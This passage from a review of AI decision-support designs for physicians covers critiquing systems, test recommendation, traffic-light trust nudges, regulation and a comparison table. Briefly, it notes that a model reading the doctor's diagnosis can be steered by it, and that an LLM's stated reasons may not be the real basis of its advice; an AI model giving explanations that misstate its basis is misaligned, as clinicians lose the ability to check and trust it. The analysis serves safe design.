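Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, asked 25 physicians to think aloud while they planned treatment for patients with sepsis. The screens offered eight kinds of information, such as recommended plans, unusual features of the case and what other doctors had done. Different kinds affected different parts of the physicians' reasoning. For example, some helped them resolve contradictions, while others led them to consider alternatives. Physicians valued information that was new to them and relevant to the decision they were making at that moment. A screen that presents all the evidence for every disease at once would often show them information that they already have or do not need for that decision.

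Patients may also prefer that AI not suggest a diagnosis. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people read about a doctor who used AI while making a decision. They trusted the decision less if the AI had suggested a diagnosis than if it had supplied only extra analyses or images.

### Comments on the doctor's own plan

A critiquing system reads the doctor's diagnosis and plan and responds only to those. For our patient, the doctor might enter "heart failure, give a diuretic", and the program might flag that the plan does not address a possible clot. This design leaves the initial reasoning to the doctor and targets omissions and premature closure. An early example is ATTENDING, which Perry Miller developed at Yale in the early 1980s to critique anaesthetists' plans.

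*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports the largest test of an LLM in this role, covering 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. It compared clinicians with and without a system that reviewed their notes in the background and showed a red, yellow or green signal. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms. OpenAI, whose model the system used, took part in the study. But the evidence is unusually strong for a design of this kind because the clinicians were seeing real patients.

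Critique is vulnerable to content steering because the program has to read the doctor's diagnosis, which can influence its output. Running the model on the findings alone, then comparing its answer with the doctor's plan in a separate step, would be safer than telling the model to ignore the diagnosis. Doctors may also take the program's silence as approval and miss whatever it missed. If the program comments too often, they will learn to dismiss its comments.

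### Help with the next step

Van Baalen, Boon and Verhoef (2021) argue that developers should build clinical reasoning support instead of decision support. In their account, a doctor has to fit many kinds of information into a coherent picture of one patient and can't hand over responsibility for it. Software can find patterns in data and show which factors led to its advice, so that the doctor can judge whether those factors are plausible and apply to this patient. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not test a system.

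*Transforming clinical reasoning* suggests that such software could have a dashboard showing the diagnoses the doctor is pursuing, plausible ones the doctor has neglected, and the findings that would best tell them apart. It would also warn doctors when they seemed about to settle on a diagnosis too early. This would suit our patient's case well, but the paper reports no trial of it.

ACTMED, the system in *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025), recommends the next test by estimating how far each available test is likely to shift the probability of disease and choosing the most informative one. When the woman's probability of a clot is 36%, a scan would raise it to about 92% or lower it to about 5%, while a test that gives the same result for clots and heart failure would leave it at 36%.

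Three experienced clinicians and two senior medical students reviewed the system's choices in simulated cases and judged 94.5% of them reasonable. However, they rated choices they had already seen, and people may accept a test they would not have picked themselves. The evaluation also didn't measure whether anyone's diagnoses improved. A doctor who approves one test after another may be deferring to the system as much as one who accepts its diagnosis.

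### A traffic light on the AI's advice

Another approach keeps the AI's answer on the screen and adds a warning about how far to trust it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, published by Qazi and colleagues in June 2026, tested such a warning. Their earlier trial had shown trained physicians following planted errors. In the new trial, they randomly assigned 72 physicians with training in AI to diagnose six written cases with or without the warning. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

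The warning, or nudge, had two parts. The first showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical test sets. The second gave each recommendation a numerical rating and a coloured light, based on the average rating from three LLMs. According to the trial's registration, the light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is higher but below 100%, and green at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 80% would average about 88% and produce a red light.

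Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' reasoning as well as their diagnoses. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points. The confidence interval includes very small benefits. Because physicians got both parts of the nudge together, we can't tell from the trial which part worked.

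The nudge may have improved physicians' judgement, or physicians may have deferred to the models that rated ChatGPT's answers instead of to ChatGPT. Which of these happened probably depends on the colour of the light. A red light marks an answer as doubtful without supplying another, so the physician still has to work out the diagnosis, whereas a green light is a further reason to accept ChatGPT's answer without thinking it through.

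Moving deference could still prevent errors. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that doctors accept half of the wrong ones, or 100. A light then turns red for 160 of the 200. Doctors accept only 20% of those, but they relax when the light isn't red and accept 75% of the other 40. They now accept 32 + 30 = 62 wrong recommendations instead of 100, even though they have become worse at catching the errors that the light misses. (The figures are invented, and they leave out right answers that doctors reject because of a false red light.)

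The trial probably makes the light look more reliable than it would be in practice. The raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 had also given the advice. Because the researchers had planted the errors, GPT-5.1 may easily have noticed a mistake it had not made. It would be less likely to object to its own real mistakes, and the other two models might share some of them. A better test would include natural errors and some misleading lights, to show whether physicians reject sound advice because of a red light or accept bad advice because of a green one.

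### What regulators require

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software is exempt from US regulation as a medical device. To qualify, it must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images or heart recordings can't qualify, even if they provide clear explanations. Hospitals can still use software that doesn't qualify, but the Food and Drug Administration regulates it as a device.

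The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to design them so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. These requirements will apply to most medical devices only after 2026.

Both laws concern what clinicians are able to do, which may differ from what they actually do. CORA's citations and the 20-hour course in Qazi's first trial gave physicians the means to check an LLM, but some still followed its errors. The reasons an LLM states may also not be the basis of its recommendation. A screen that shows the patient's findings for and against each diagnosis side by side gives doctors something to review without needing to know how the model works, but neither law requires one.

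### Matching designs to failures

| Design | Main failure it targets | Strength of evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor records a differential first | Anchoring on the AI's answer | Moderate for less deference, weak for better accuracy | Doctors may ignore good advice |
| Early unranked list | Never thinking of the right disease | Moderate: randomised trials with simulated patients | False reassurance |
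| Waiting for or requesting the answer | Accepting advice without thought | Moderate in laypeople, weak in clinicians | Delay, and users dislike it |
| Evidence for and against each hypothesis | Fixation and premature closure | Moderate in laypeople, weak in clinicians | Effort, and lost right answers if the AI is very accurate |
| Two competing diagnoses | Accepting a single verdict | Weak: a gain among experienced users | Overload, and both diagnoses may be wrong |
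| Critique of the doctor's plan | Omissions and premature closure | Moderate: one large study in clinics | Content steering and too many alerts |
| Advice on the next test | Poor choice of tests | Weak: ratings by five reviewers | Deference to each step |
| Traffic light on the AI's advice | Accepting wrong advice | Moderate: one randomised trial with planted errors | Deference to the light |
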